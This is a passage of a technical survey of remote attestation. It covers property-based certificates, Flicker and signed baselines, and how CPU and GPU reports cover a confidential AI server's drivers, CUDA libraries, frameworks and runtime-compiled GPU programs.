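In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), Sadeghi and Stüble raised several objections to binary attestation, in which a verifier identifies software by the hashes of its exact bytes. A content provider that wanted to check its customers' PCs would in theory have to analyse every operating system at every patch level. Since it can't, it would approve a few common configurations and shut out Linux users, however secure their machines were. Each report would also give the provider an exact inventory of the customer's software, which would help an attacker who obtained it.

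They also worried about sealing. Updates can lock owners out of their data, and a backup may be useless on a second machine that is just as secure but runs different software. An application vendor could even seal documents to its own program, so that OpenOffice, for example, could not read Word files.

Sadeghi and Stüble proposed that machines attest to properties instead of hashes. A property is an aspect of a platform's behaviour that matters for some requirement, for example that the operating system strictly separates processes. Two machines can have the same property even if all their hashes differ.

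A TPM cannot determine whether a kernel separates processes properly. Sadeghi and Stüble considered it difficult, if not impossible, for any component to determine this in practice, so they gave the task to a trusted third party, called a certifier. The certifier evaluates a configuration and signs a property certificate, which links the configuration's hash to the property. In one of their designs, the verifier specifies the property it requires and a certifier it trusts. The TPM checks that the certificate covers the configuration it has measured, then signs the property together with the verifier's nonce. The verifier never receives the hash. This design needs a TPM with extra functions. They also described a version that runs in software, but the verifier then has to trust that software and the operating system beneath it.

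When kernel B comes out, the certifier evaluates it and issues a certificate, which the machine's owner downloads. The verifier does nothing. Sealed keys can also survive the update: the owner presents a certificate showing that B has the same properties, and the old system reseals the key for B before the restart.

Kernel A is harder to handle because its certificate remains valid after someone discovers the flaw. The certifier has to revoke it, and every verifier has to learn of the revocation. Short-lived certificates would limit the delay, but Sadeghi and Stüble called this solution "simple but unsatisfying". If certificates lasted 30 days, a machine could keep using kernel A's certificate for up to 30 days after the discovery, and the certifier would have to renew the certificate of every sound configuration each month.

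They did not specify how a certifier would evaluate a property, though they suggested Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, as a model. Evaluation can delay security updates. If a supplier releases twelve kernels a year and each evaluation takes two weeks, the newest kernel has no certificate for 24 weeks. During those weeks, a customer has to choose between running a kernel with a known flaw and failing attestation.

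*Property Attestation* (Poritz, Schunter and colleagues at IBM, 2004) proposed a design for ordinary TPMs that places a "verification proxy" between the machine and the verifier. The machine sends the proxy its quote and event log over a confidential channel. The proxy checks them, looks up certificates for the components in the log and sends the verifier a signed statement of the machine's properties. Since a certificate can cover a single component, kernel B may need only one certificate, however many firmware versions it runs with.

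The proxy could be a separate machine, such as a company's firewall, or an isolated compartment on the machine it checks. Either way, the verifier needs a reason to trust it. Poritz and colleagues had the proxy prove its integrity by ordinary hash-based attestation. They assumed that only a few proxy configurations would be approved, so a verifier would need only a short list of hashes. But if the proxy runs on kernel A, the update changes the proxy's measurements too, and every verifier has to amend its list.

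### Hiding the configuration from the verifier

IBM's proxy gets a full list of what the machine runs. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) describes how the machine itself can prove that it has a certificate without showing it to anyone. The certifier can go offline once it has issued its certificates.

The certifier publishes five numbers, n, R, T, S and Z, and keeps the prime factors of n secret. To certify that configuration c has property p, it chooses a random prime e and a random number v, and finds the number A for which

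Z = A^e × R^c × T^p × S^v (mod n)

where "mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts. The certificate consists of A, e and v. Nobody knows a practical way to forge one without the factors of n.

An attestation starts when the verifier sends a nonce. The TPM chooses a random number r and computes a commitment to its configuration, using public numbers g, h and q:

C = g^c × h^r (mod q)

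C reveals nothing about c, because any configuration could have produced C with a suitable r. The TPM signs C along with the nonce and passes C, r and the signature to the host (the rest of the machine).

The host then disguises the certificate. It picks a random number w and replaces A with A × S^w and v with v − e × w. The new numbers still satisfy the certifier's equation, because raising S^w to the power e adds e × w to the exponent of S, and the change to v subtracts the same amount. A verifier that sees two disguised versions of A cannot tell that they came from the same certificate.

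Finally, the host sends the verifier C, the TPM's signature, the disguised A and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the host knows values of c, e, v and r that satisfy both equations, with the same c in each, without revealing those values. The TPM's signature links C to a genuine TPM, and the proof links C to a certificate for property p. If both are valid, the verifier knows that the machine has some configuration certified for p, but not which one.

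After the flaw in kernel A becomes known, the certifier would usually publish a list of revoked configurations, and the host has to prove that its own is not among them. For each revoked value d, the host and the verifier both divide C by g^d, which leaves h^r if c equals d. The host divides h^r by what remains, raises the quotient to a random power and sends the result with a proof that it calculated correctly. If the result is 1, c equals d and the verifier rejects the machine.

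Chen and colleagues defined a configuration as the full set of PCR values, so their certifier has to handle every combination of components. In the earlier fleet of five hardware models, kernel B can occur in 90 configurations, so it needs 90 certificates. Withdrawing kernel A adds 90 entries to the revocation list, and a machine has to make 90 comparisons each time it proves that it runs none of those configurations. The verifier needs an up-to-date revocation list instead of reference values.

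The verifier also bears the risk of the certifier's mistakes. Chen and colleagues expected certifiers to be liable for intentional misbehaviour but not for weaknesses they failed to detect, as is common for safety and security tests. A bank that lost money because of the flaw in kernel A would presumably have no claim against the certifier.

### Agreeing on a set without a certifier

Two people who want to communicate privately may have no certifier that both trust. For such cases, *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Chen, Löhr and colleagues, 2008) proposes a protocol in which a machine proves that its configuration belongs to a set the two sides have agreed on.

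The TPM computes and signs the same kind of commitment, C = g^c × h^r. The host then divides C by g raised to each configuration in the agreed set. Suppose the set contains 20, 30 and 35, and the machine's configuration is 35. The three divisions leave g^15 × h^r, g^5 × h^r and h^r. The host has r, so it can use r as the secret key for the public key h^r. It has no secret key for the other two results.

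The host now makes a ring signature, which proves that the signer holds the secret key for one of several public keys without revealing which one. The verifier knows C and the set, so it can do the same three divisions and check the ring signature against the results. It also checks the TPM's signature on C and the nonce. A machine whose configuration is outside the set has no usable secret key, so it fails verification.

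This version still needs a set of configurations that both parties agree on before they start, and a "property" is membership of that set. They have to add kernel B's configurations when it appears and remove A's once they know about the flaw. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that some parties could not judge configurations themselves and would have to rely on others. The protocol removes the need for one certifier that everybody trusts, but each pair of parties still has to maintain a list.

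The set also has to be large enough to conceal the configuration. If it has only two members, the verifier can guess correctly half the time. The verifier can also run the protocol repeatedly with different sets and look for the configurations they have in common. A larger set makes the signature longer, because the signature contains one number per member plus one more. At the suggested 20 bytes per number, the 360 configurations in the example would produce a signature of about 7 kilobytes. That is a small burden compared with deciding which 360 configurations to trust. The TPMs of the time could do the necessary arithmetic but had no command for signing such a commitment, so manufacturers would have had to change the TPM firmware.

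### How much work a shared certifier saves

If V verifiers each keep their own list of N configurations, they maintain V × N entries in total. With one shared certifier, the certifier issues N certificates, and each verifier decides once whether to trust it. The table applies this to 200 verifiers that all accept the example fleet of five models.

| Who keeps the records | What each record covers | Records before the update | New records for kernel B |
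|---|---|---:|---:|
| 200 separate verifiers | Whole configuration | 72,000 | 18,000 |
| One certifier | Whole configuration | 360 | 90 |
| 200 separate verifiers | Single component | 4,800 | 200 |
| One certifier | Single component | 24 | 1 |

Each of the 200 verifiers has to decide whether to trust the certifier, but they do not have to repeat that decision with every release. Several certifiers can also divide the work. If seven suppliers each certify their own products, there are still only 24 component certificates, and the 200 verifiers make up to 1,400 trust decisions.

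Most of this saving comes from sharing, so verifiers would also get it if the suppliers published signed reference values. A property certificate is more useful to a verifier that cannot judge software, because the certifier has evaluated the kernel as well as identified it. It also costs more to produce, and the cost rises if verifiers want different properties, since a content provider and a privacy-conscious customer may need separate certificates for the same kernel. Sadeghi and Stüble suggested that interested parties agree on a few standard profiles to limit the number of certificates.

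Verifiers that rely on the same certifier also share its mistakes. If the certifier overlooks a flaw in kernel B, all 200 verifiers will accept the kernel, whereas a few might have noticed the flaw if each had kept its own list.

### Checking what a program does

A certifier judges software before it runs, whereas *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) proposed checking it on the machine itself. The paper pointed out that a verifier uses a program's hash, such as that of Outlook 5.1, to infer whether the program obeys a security policy, and can do so only because it trusts the vendor. It also noted that a list of hashes can discourage updates, since users may put off a patch to keep passing attestation.

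Haldar and colleagues' method applies to programs written for a language virtual machine such as Java's, which executes portable code and controls everything the program does. The virtual machines that cloud customers rent are different because they imitate a whole computer. The verifier sends its requirements to a trusted version of the language virtual machine. This virtual machine can inspect the program's code and confirm, for example, that it uses a restricted interface that does not allow arbitrary network connections. It can also monitor the program's inputs and state as it runs, and execute test code that the verifier supplies. The virtual machine then attests to the results. The researchers built a prototype with two applications, a simple peer-to-peer network and a distributed computing program.

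If the program's developer releases a new version, the virtual machine checks it like the old one, so the verifier needs no new hash. This doesn't help with kernel B, which runs beneath the virtual machine, because Haldar and colleagues still attested everything up to and including the virtual machine by its hash. A kernel also consists of native machine code, which they considered too low-level for this kind of analysis.

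Seven years later, researchers at Cornell University built Nexus, an operating system that supports such checks for ordinary programs. *Logical Attestation*, by Sirer, de Bruijn and colleagues, gives the example of a file whose contents must not leak before a certain date. In Nexus, the disk and network drivers run as separate processes, and other programs can reach them only by sending messages. An analysis program maps which processes can send messages to which others. If no chain of messages can lead from the program that reads the file to either driver, the analysis program reports this to the operating system, which can then let the program open the file, whatever its hash.

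The verifier still has to trust the Nexus kernel and the analysis program. On first boot, the TPM creates a key for the kernel and ties it to the current PCR values, so a modified kernel can't use the key. A legitimate kernel update also changes those values, so the new kernel would need a new key and verifiers would need a reason to accept that key.

In *Property-based Remote Attestation*, a blog post from the time, Bechtold expected property certificates to be easier to implement than semantic attestation and to suit more applications. He also wondered whether any of these proposals would be used outside research.

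### Measuring less code

The kernel update would not matter to the verifier if the kernel could not affect the result. *Flicker* (McCune, Parno and colleagues, 2008) achieved this for small tasks by suspending the operating system while the sensitive code ran. As few as 250 lines of Flicker's code had to be trustworthy, in addition to the task's own code. McCune, Parno and colleagues estimated that the Xen hypervisor, which runs several operating systems on one machine, would add almost 50,000 lines, not counting the operating system that helps manage it.

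One of their examples is a server that checks a user's password. The developer packages the password-checking code separately from the rest of the server. When a user logs in, the server suspends Linux and issues a special processor instruction. The processor blocks interrupts, debuggers and direct access to the code's memory by other devices. It also has the TPM reset PCR 17 to zero and extend it with the hash of the code. The code, which can be at most 64 kilobytes, checks the password, erases its secrets and resumes Linux. Ordinary software cannot reset PCR 17, and a restart sets it to −1 instead of zero, so a verifier can tell from the quote that the processor started this code in isolation.

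A verifier needs a reference value for the password checker but not for the kernel, so its list stays the same when kernel B replaces kernel A. The user's password was safe from the software around the checker even while the flawed kernel was installed. The verifier needs a new hash if the developer changes the password checker, but the checker's few hundred lines of code should change less often than an operating system.

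Flicker shortens the list of hashes by leaving most of the machine unprotected. An attacker who exploits the flaw in kernel A can't read the password during the check, but can still read the user's files afterwards or shut the server down. A program that needs files, a network connection and several processors at once would have to include much of an operating system in the measured code, and the list would grow again. McCune and colleagues also reported that switching in and out of isolation was slow on the hardware of the time.

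Many compromises are possible between a log of every file and a hash of one small program. A hypervisor, which runs beneath the operating system, could list every file the system has loaded, give one hash for the whole disk image, or name only the supplier that signed the image. A verifier that receives the full list can reject a machine because of a single bad driver, but it needs thousands of reference values. If it receives only the supplier's name, it needs just one reference value but cannot tell which of the supplier's kernels the machine is running.

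### Accepting a signing key

Most of the verification services described earlier have accepted this loss of detail for at least part of the boot. With Secure Boot on, the software at each stage checks the next stage's signature before starting it, and the event log records which key the software accepted. The verifier can then check the log entries against rules, for example that a trusted key signed the kernel and that the firmware version is on an approved list.

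The supplier signs kernel B with the same key as kernel A, so machines that install B pass immediately. In the table above, the 200 verifiers that kept separate component lists had to add 200 entries for kernel B, but under this policy they add none. The signature shows that the supplier released B. It does not show that the supplier evaluated B against a stated requirement, as a property certifier would. Sirer and colleagues put vendor signatures in the same category as hashes because in both cases the verifier trusts the software "by fiat" and nobody has to analyse what it does.

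The policy also depends on the code that checked the signature. If an attacker has replaced the firmware, the replacement could record the supplier's key in the log without checking any signature. The verifier therefore still needs reference values for the firmware, or some other reason to trust it. Since the log's descriptive notes are only hints, the verifier should also hash the recorded key and compare the result with the measurement in the log.

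### Signing the baseline

A company can have its own security team approve each update instead of relying on the supplier. The team installs kernel B on a test machine, collects the new PCR values and signs them as a baseline. Verifiers accept any PCR values that carry the team's signature, so they need only the team's public key. The team now maintains the list instead of the verifiers, and it still has to prepare a baseline for every combination it allows. In the example fleet, kernel B needs 90 baselines if each covers the whole boot, but only three if each covers just PCR 9, where GRUB records the kernel and the initrd.

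The team's key can also protect sealed data through a TPM 2.0 function called PolicyAuthorize. The owner seals a disk key to the team's public key. When the machine starts, it gives the TPM a policy that lists the expected PCR values, together with the team's signature on that policy. The TPM checks the signature, compares the listed values with its current ones and releases the disk key if they match. When kernel B arrives, the team distributes a new signed policy, and nobody has to seal the disk key again.

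Unmitigated Risk ranks exact PCR matching as the strongest approach, but also the one that takes the most work to operate. Event-log policies rank second and signed baselines third. Checking only the TPM's identity ranks last, and it proves nothing about the software. The post predicts that most organisations will combine these approaches, for example by using exact matching for the most sensitive operations and log policies for managed servers.

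### Old releases under a trusted key

The signature on kernel A remains valid after the flaw is discovered, so a verifier that accepts the supplier's key still accepts A, along with every other kernel the supplier has signed with that key. If the supplier has released twelve kernels a year for five years, 60 kernels pass, compared with four on the approved list in the earlier example. An attacker who controls a machine can install whichever of the 60 has the most useful flaw and still pass attestation. The supplier may also have used the key to sign test versions that it never meant customers to use. Anyone who steals the key can sign malware that will also pass.

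Signed baselines have the same weakness. An attacker with access to the machine can reinstall kernel A, present its old signed policy and obtain the disk key from the TPM. The team can prevent this by writing A's policy in advance so that it works only while a counter in the TPM, which can only go up, is within a set limit. After the update, the team raises the counter past that limit.

For attestation, the verifier can keep a list of revoked hashes. An attacker could evade an ordinary list of forbidden hashes by changing one byte of the kernel, but here that change would invalidate the kernel's signature. The list can therefore cover every kernel that the operator no longer accepts, with at most 56 entries. The verifier has to look up the kernel's own hash in the log, because checking only the signing key cannot distinguish A from B.

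A minimum version number, like the one described earlier for firmware, is simpler to maintain, provided the supplier includes a version number in the signed part of each kernel. This works well when releases form a single sequence. But suppliers often maintain several series at once, and a repaired kernel from an older series may have a lower number than a flawed one from a newer series. The verifier then needs a minimum for each series.

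The supplier could also switch to a new signing key and ask verifiers to stop accepting the old one. This deals with a stolen key as well as old releases, but verifiers would then reject every machine that has not yet installed a kernel signed with the new key, even if its current kernel has no known flaw.

These measures all depend on the verifier learning of the flaw in time. Haldar and colleagues warned that verifiers might keep accepting a revoked certificate until they next checked the revocation list, and that checking it at every attestation would be very inefficient. If 200 verifiers manage their own policies, each has to revoke kernel A, just as each would have had to delete its hash from an approved list. Accepting a signer spares them the work of approving kernel B, but it makes a missed revocation more dangerous because an operator who neglects revocations may not notice any problem.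 With a neglected approved list, the operator would soon see healthy machines fail.

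## Which parts of an AI software stack are measured, and by whom?

A verifier can check software against its list of hashes or trusted signers only if something has measured that software. On a rented AI server, the processor signs a report, called a quote, about the confidential VM, and the GPU signs a report about itself. Suppose a hospital runs a language model on such a server and releases the key to its patient records only if both reports are acceptable. By default, the reports cover the firmware, the kernel and parts of the GPU. They leave out most of the software that handles the records, including the CUDA libraries, which let programs use NVIDIA's GPUs, and the machine-learning (ML) framework, such as PyTorch, that runs the model.

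### From the processor to the file system

On an Intel server, the lowest of these layers is the TDX module, the security firmware that separates the confidential VM from the host. The processor measures the module when it loads, and Intel supplies the reference value. The TDX module then records the launch measurement, normally of the guest firmware, in the MRTD register. Four Runtime Measurement Registers (RTMRs) cover the rest of the boot, as Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains.

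Suppliers use these registers differently. On Secret Network's VMs, according to its *Attestation report key fields*, RTMR1 holds the kernel's hash and RTMR2 covers the command line and the initial RAM disk. enclaive's *Attestation Report* lists all three under RTMR1. If the hospital accepts four kernels, two command lines and three RAM disks, RTMR1 has 24 acceptable values under enclaive's arrangement. Under Secret Network's, RTMR1 has four and RTMR2 has six. The hospital therefore has to know how its VM boots before it can calculate what any register should contain.

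These measurements may not cover the disk the VM runs its programs from. An image builder can include that disk by using dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks every block of a read-only disk against a single hash. If that hash is on the kernel's command line, the register that covers the command line also covers the disk. IMA is the other common option.

On Google's SEV-SNP machines, evidence about the boot loader and kernel comes from a virtual TPM that Google manages, so a hospital that relies on this evidence has to trust Google for it.

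The table lists the layers on an Intel server from the bottom up. The image builder is whoever assembled the VM's disk image, which may be the hospital itself.

| Layer | What measures it | Where the value appears | Who supplies the reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU security firmware | Processor | TDX quote | Intel |
| Guest firmware | TDX module | MRTD | Cloud provider or firmware builder |
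| Kernel and boot parameters | Guest firmware and boot loader | RTMR1, or RTMR1 and RTMR2 | Image builder |
| Root file system | Nothing by default; dm-verity or IMA can cover it | An RTMR or IMA's log | Image builder |
| GPU firmware in flash memory (VBIOS) | GPU | GPU report | NVIDIA |
| GPU firmware that the driver loads | GPU | GPU report, under "driver" | NVIDIA |
| GPU driver on the CPU side | Nothing by default; same options as the file system | CPU-side evidence only | Image builder; NVIDIA or the Linux distributor may sign the driver |
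| CUDA libraries | Same options as the file system | CPU-side evidence only | Image builder |
| ML framework | Same options as the file system | CPU-side evidence only | Image builder |
| Container | Guest software, if someone sets it up | Usually RTMR3 or a separate signed report | Container's builder |
| Model weights | Guest software, if someone sets it up | Usually RTMR3 or a separate signed report | Model's owner |
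| Configuration | Guest software, or an identifier set at launch | RTMR3 or a TDX configuration field | Operator |
| GPU code compiled at run time | Nothing | Nowhere | Nobody |

### The GPU's report, step by step

NVIDIA's confidential computing system is largely closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed how it works on an H100 GPU by intercepting traffic between the driver, NVIDIA's tools and the chip (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026).

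The verifier, in this case a program inside the VM, first collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies two, one for an identity key that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture and one for an attestation key that the GPU derives from a secret in the chip and measurements of its firmware. Different firmware therefore leads to a different attestation key. The driver supplies the other three certificates, which connect the identity key to NVIDIA. The last is NVIDIA's root certificate, which the verifier replaces with its own copy because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. The verifier then checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

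Next, the verifier sends a 32-byte nonce and receives a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with room for the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A separate block of data identifies the driver and VBIOS versions.

The verifier uses these identifiers to find the right reference values. NVIDIA publishes one reference integrity manifest (RIM) for each driver release on a given chip and another for each VBIOS. For example, NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows how to fetch the file "NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05", whose name gives the chip and the driver version. The verifier checks the signature and certificates of both the driver and VBIOS manifests. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, verifiers also check the status of the signing certificate, so NVIDIA can withdraw a manifest by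 revoking its certificate.

Finally, the verifier combines the two files into one list and compares it with the report, position by position. It also checks that the files do not both cover the same position. A single mismatch makes the attestation fail. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

This arrangement avoids two of the problems that PC owners had. The supplier generates the reference values while it builds the driver and VBIOS, and anyone with a supported GPU can get them from one place. The report also lists component values separately, so the hospital doesn't need a file for every combination of versions. If it accepts six driver releases and four VBIOS versions, it needs ten files instead of 24.

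An old release with a known flaw still passes if its file remains valid, because the verifier fetches the file for whatever version the GPU reports. The result includes both version numbers, and the hospital can set a minimum for each.

The hospital also has to trust NVIDIA about what the values represent. The entries in the example file are named "Measurement_0", "Measurement_1" and so on, and NVIDIA gives only general categories for them. These include fixed hardware settings, VBIOS firmware, states that the hardware enters at boot and while running, and driver microcode. The measurements therefore depend on more than software. For example, they change when NVIDIA's diagnostics permanently switch off a faulty memory channel, according to NVIDIA's advisory on that repair.

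### What the "driver" measurement covers

The GPU's report includes driver measurements, which is confusing because the driver runs on the CPU. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer wrote that they had assumed the measurements were hashes of NVIDIA's kernel modules, the files that contain the driver. But when the developer loaded a modified module they had compiled for another project, the GPU still passed attestation.

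According to the reply in the thread, the driver loads firmware onto the GPU when it starts. The GPU measures this firmware, along with the VBIOS and the chip's fuses, and signs the results. The same reply says that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly."

"Driver" in the GPU's report means the GPU firmware that comes with a particular driver release. NVIDIA's own list supports this, since it refers to driver microcode that the GPU loads and executes. Gu and colleagues also watched the driver pass two firmware images, usually bundled with the driver release, to a security processor on the GPU. The security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the first image before running it, and the first image then checks the second. The second image runs the GPU's control processor, which handles start-up and manages resources.

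A tampered driver could leak the hospital's patient records while the GPU's report remained valid. The driver negotiates the secret from which the VM and GPU derive all the keys that encrypt traffic between them. A malicious driver could copy those keys to the cloud operator, who can already see the encrypted traffic. An attacker could write such a driver without reverse engineering, because NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel modules.

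Google Cloud therefore treats the driver and the GPU as separate things to attest. It recommends Secure Boot, which lets the VM load only GPU drivers that the Linux distribution has signed. Secure Boot also accepts a signer instead of a hash, so an old signed driver will load as well as a new one. The developer on NVIDIA's forum suggested IMA or dm-verity instead, either of which can tie the driver to exact bytes.

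### CUDA libraries, frameworks and models

The GPU's report covers nothing above the driver's firmware. Another forum user asked, in *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, whether the report could identify the program, container or model in use. The standard result, as listed in version 3.0 of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, has 31 detailed claims for each GPU, such as its model, its driver and VBIOS versions, and whether debugging is on. None of them identifies a program, a CUDA library, an ML framework, a container or a set of weights.

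The CPU side has to cover these layers, and even libraries that seem unrelated to the GPU can matter. Asad and Grunseid traced more than 8 gigabytes of data moving from a GPU to a confidential VM and found that OpenSSL, a general-purpose encryption library, was decrypting it. A modified copy of OpenSSL could save the model's answers as they passed through. NVIDIA supplies no reference value for that file in its GPU manifests, so the hospital needs one from elsewhere.

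The experiments also used a version of SGLang, a program for serving language models, modified with fixes for confidential computing. Even if SGLang's developers published a hash for every official release, none would match this version, so whoever built it would have to supply its hash.

The hospital can use software inside the VM to measure whatever the boot process left out. Google Cloud lets users extend RTMR3 with their own measurements. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a program can do this in recent versions of Linux by writing a 48-byte value to a special file. A start-up program could hash the container, the configuration and the model weights, then add the hashes to RTMR3 in that order. If the program also keeps a log of the hashes, the hospital needs one reference value for each acceptable item instead of one for each combination.

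The developer of an openly published model could supply the hash of its weights, but only the hospital can supply the hash for a model it has trained further on its own data. The measurement is only as reliable as the start-up program, so the file system that contains this program needs its own reference value.

TDX also has fields for configuration. The Linux kernel documentation describes MRCONFIGID and MROWNERCONFIG as 48-byte identifiers that software defines and nobody can change once the VM exists. An operator could set one to the hash of a settings file. The processor does not read the file, so a program in the VM has to hash it and refuse to continue if the result differs from the identifier.

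Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate version of this approach, called *EnclaveX*. An administrator of Kubernetes, the software that many cloud companies use to manage containers, can open a command line inside a confidential VM and read its data, even though the host can't read the VM's memory. EnclaveX therefore gives decryption keys to a particular application instead of to the whole VM.

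The user first writes a policy that lists acceptable measurements and sends it to an attestation service, which runs in its own protected memory. When the VM boots, the firmware measures the guest operating system, including a kernel module. This module has the GPU attested and sends the evidence for both the VM and the GPU to the service. If the evidence is acceptable, the service gives the module a signing key. The module then hashes the running ML application, signs the result and sends it to the service. If the hash matches the policy, the service releases the decryption keys to the application. The researchers also disabled memory dumps so that an administrator could not copy the application's memory.

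In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200 GPU, EnclaveX ran as fast as an ordinary confidential VM. Some of the researchers work for Scontain, the company behind the underlying software, but the result is plausible because the module does most of its work before the model starts answering. The user still has to put a new application hash in the policy whenever the application changes.

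### Combining the CPU and GPU results

The hospital needs both reports because the VM could have a malicious driver, or the GPU vulnerable firmware, even if the other is sound. Intel (2026) describes how its verification service, Trust Authority, combines them. A client program in the VM collects the TDX quote and the GPU's evidence and sends both to Intel. Intel checks the quote itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with the RIMs and returns a signed token. Intel checks NVIDIA's certificate and includes NVIDIA's token in its own token. One request can cover eight GPUs, and the response gives a single pass-or-fail result for the group and separate details for each GPU.

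Intel can verify that the quote is genuine, but the hospital has to supply the approved RTMR values for its image. A token showing success for all eight GPUs could come from a VM with an unapproved kernel.

If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no combined token. Customers can avoid that dependency by having Trust Authority use a local GPU verifier, but this verifier still gets its RIMs and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's instructions for confidential containers set up Trustee, an open-source verifier, to use NVIDIA's cloud service by default. NVIDIA recommends the cloud service in the title of its guide, *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. A customer who follows this advice relies on NVIDIA to make the GPU, supply its reference values and judge whether the GPU's measurements match them.

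Two valid reports might also come from different machines. An attacker could run the model on an unprotected GPU, forward the hospital's nonce to a genuine confidential GPU elsewhere and present that GPU's report. The nonce and every signature would be correct. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft standard for combined attestation results on Microsoft's Azure cloud, requires a cryptographic link between the processor, the VM and the GPUs to prevent such substitution. The driver can help provide this link because it sets up the encrypted session with the GPU that the VM actually uses. The hospital can rely on the link only if the CPU side has measured the driver and the program that collects the evidence.

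### Code that does not exist at load time

All the measurements described so far cover files or firmware that existed before the server started. ML frameworks also create new code while they run, in the form of small GPU programs that, for example, multiply two matrices. Engineers call these programs kernels, but they are unrelated to an operating system's kernel.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a GPU program normally reaches the chip. A compiler translates the source code into PTX, an intermediate language, and then into machine code for a particular type of GPU. If the developer does both steps in advance, the machine code is part of the application's files, and a hash of those files covers it. But the second step can also happen when the program launches, and then the hash covers the PTX but not the machine code that NVIDIA's driver makes from it.

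Other tools generate the whole program at run time. Triton is a language and compiler for GPU programs, unrelated to NVIDIA's inference server of the same name. PyTorch's compiler translates a model's Python code into GPU programs, often through Triton. The generated program can depend on the compiler version, the type of GPU and the size of the input. Compilers may also time several variants of a program and keep the fastest, which is called autotuning.

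A compiler can have many possible outputs. Suppose it can divide a calculation into blocks of four possible sizes, use three possible numbers of threads and load data in two ways. Each program then has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 variants. A model that needs 50 such programs has up to 1,200 possible hashes for one compiler version, one type of GPU and one input size.

Confidential mode may make the choice of variant less predictable. NVIDIA restricts precise timing on the GPU in this mode because timings can leak information. Asad and Grunseid found that one common timing function could return negative values, and warned that autotuning choices based on it could not be trusted. Two identical servers might therefore choose different variants.

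The verifier can approve the compiler instead of its output. In the example, it would accept one hash each for the compiler, the model's source code and the settings, in place of the 1,200. The verifier does not need to identify which variant the compiler produced, because it trusts the compiler to always translate the source correctly.

The compiler's hash is not enough without the other two, because a sound compiler will faithfully translate a malicious program. Sailer and colleagues measured bash scripts for the same reason. For PyTorch, the hospital has to include any Python code that comes with the model. It also has to trust the compiler to be free of serious bugs, since nobody checks the machine code afterwards.

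Another weakness is that compilers often save the programs they generate so that the server can reuse them after a restart. If an attacker can alter these files, the server may load malicious code without running the approved compiler. The hospital could delete the files at each start, or keep them where only approved software can write. It could also compile everything in advance, include the results in the measured image and turn off compilation at run time. The hashes would then be known, but the server could no longer generate a program for an input size that nobody had anticipated.

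Measuring the compiler also doesn't protect a program after compilation. The GPU decrypts each program that arrives from the VM and checks that nobody altered it on the way, but it doesn't check that it is the right program. Lindenmeier and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's runtime software doesn't check this either. In their example, a robot has several legitimate vision programs. An attacker could swap the one that detects obstacles for another of them that usually reports none, and every file on the robot would still have an approved hash. NVIDIA's GPU memory also has no setting that marks data as non-executable, so an attacker who can write data there may be able to run it as code.

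Researchers have tried measuring GPU programs closer to the moment they run. *SAGE* (2022) describes a method for NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs in which a protected program on the CPU acts as a local verifier and establishes trusted code on the GPU. That code can confirm that a GPU program is unmodified before it starts. But the verifier needs the correct hash, and getting one is still a problem for a program generated a moment earlier.

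WarpGuard also follows the program as it runs. It identifies each GPU program by its contents and checks whether the application may launch that program from that point in its code. It then traces the program's path through its branches, as C-FLAT did on the CPU. A GPU may run thousands of threads at once, so WarpGuard records one path for each group of 32 threads that execute the same instruction together, and splits the record only when those threads take different branches. In tests on a small computer for robots and similar devices, it detected an attack that redirected a GPU program by overwriting a return address. The paper describes the overhead on eight AI workloads as moderate.

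WarpGuard trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and the CUDA software, so a verifier would still need reference values for all three. It also compares each GPU program with a map of permitted paths that the verifier prepares in advance. A newly generated program would presumably need a new map before it could pass.

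## How fast do GPU drivers, CUDA libraries and ML frameworks change?

The hospital has to revise its approved list whenever it installs a new driver, library or framework. How often it gets a new driver depends on which release series, or branch, it follows. NVIDIA maintains several branches at once and names each after the first number in its versions, so driver 580.126.16 belongs to the R580 branch. An operator can stay on one branch and install only its updates.

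### Driver releases in 2026

NVIDIA released seven new Linux versions in the R580 branch in the six months to 8 July 2026, a pace of about fourteen a year. In NVIDIA's list of data-centre drivers, all seven follow a Windows version released on 8 January 2026. The releases were unevenly spaced. NVIDIA released 580.126.16 on 9 February, but four versions came out in the ten weeks after 28 April, including one dated 15 June in NVIDIA's *Version 580.167.08(Linux)* (2026).

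Other branches changed less often:

| Branch | New Linux versions, January to early July 2026 | Versions that fixed security flaws |
|---|---:|---|
| R535 | 2 | 535.288.01 (13 January), 535.309.01 (by 18 May) |
| R570 | 1 | Probably 570.211.01 (13 January) |
| R580 | 7 | 580.159.03 (28 April), possibly others |
| R595 | 2 | 595.71.05 (28 April) |

The list has no dates, so the figure for R595 assumes that the branch began in 2026. The figures also omit some drivers that a customer might install. For example, NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.3* includes Linux driver 610.43.02, from a branch that was not on the data-centre list in July.

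An operator who wants few updates could choose R535, which is much older than R580 but was still getting security fixes in May 2026. It has had 18 Linux versions in all. The drawback is an older CUDA Toolkit, since NVIDIA pairs R535 with version 12 and R580 with version 13 in its release notes.

### Releases that fixed security flaws

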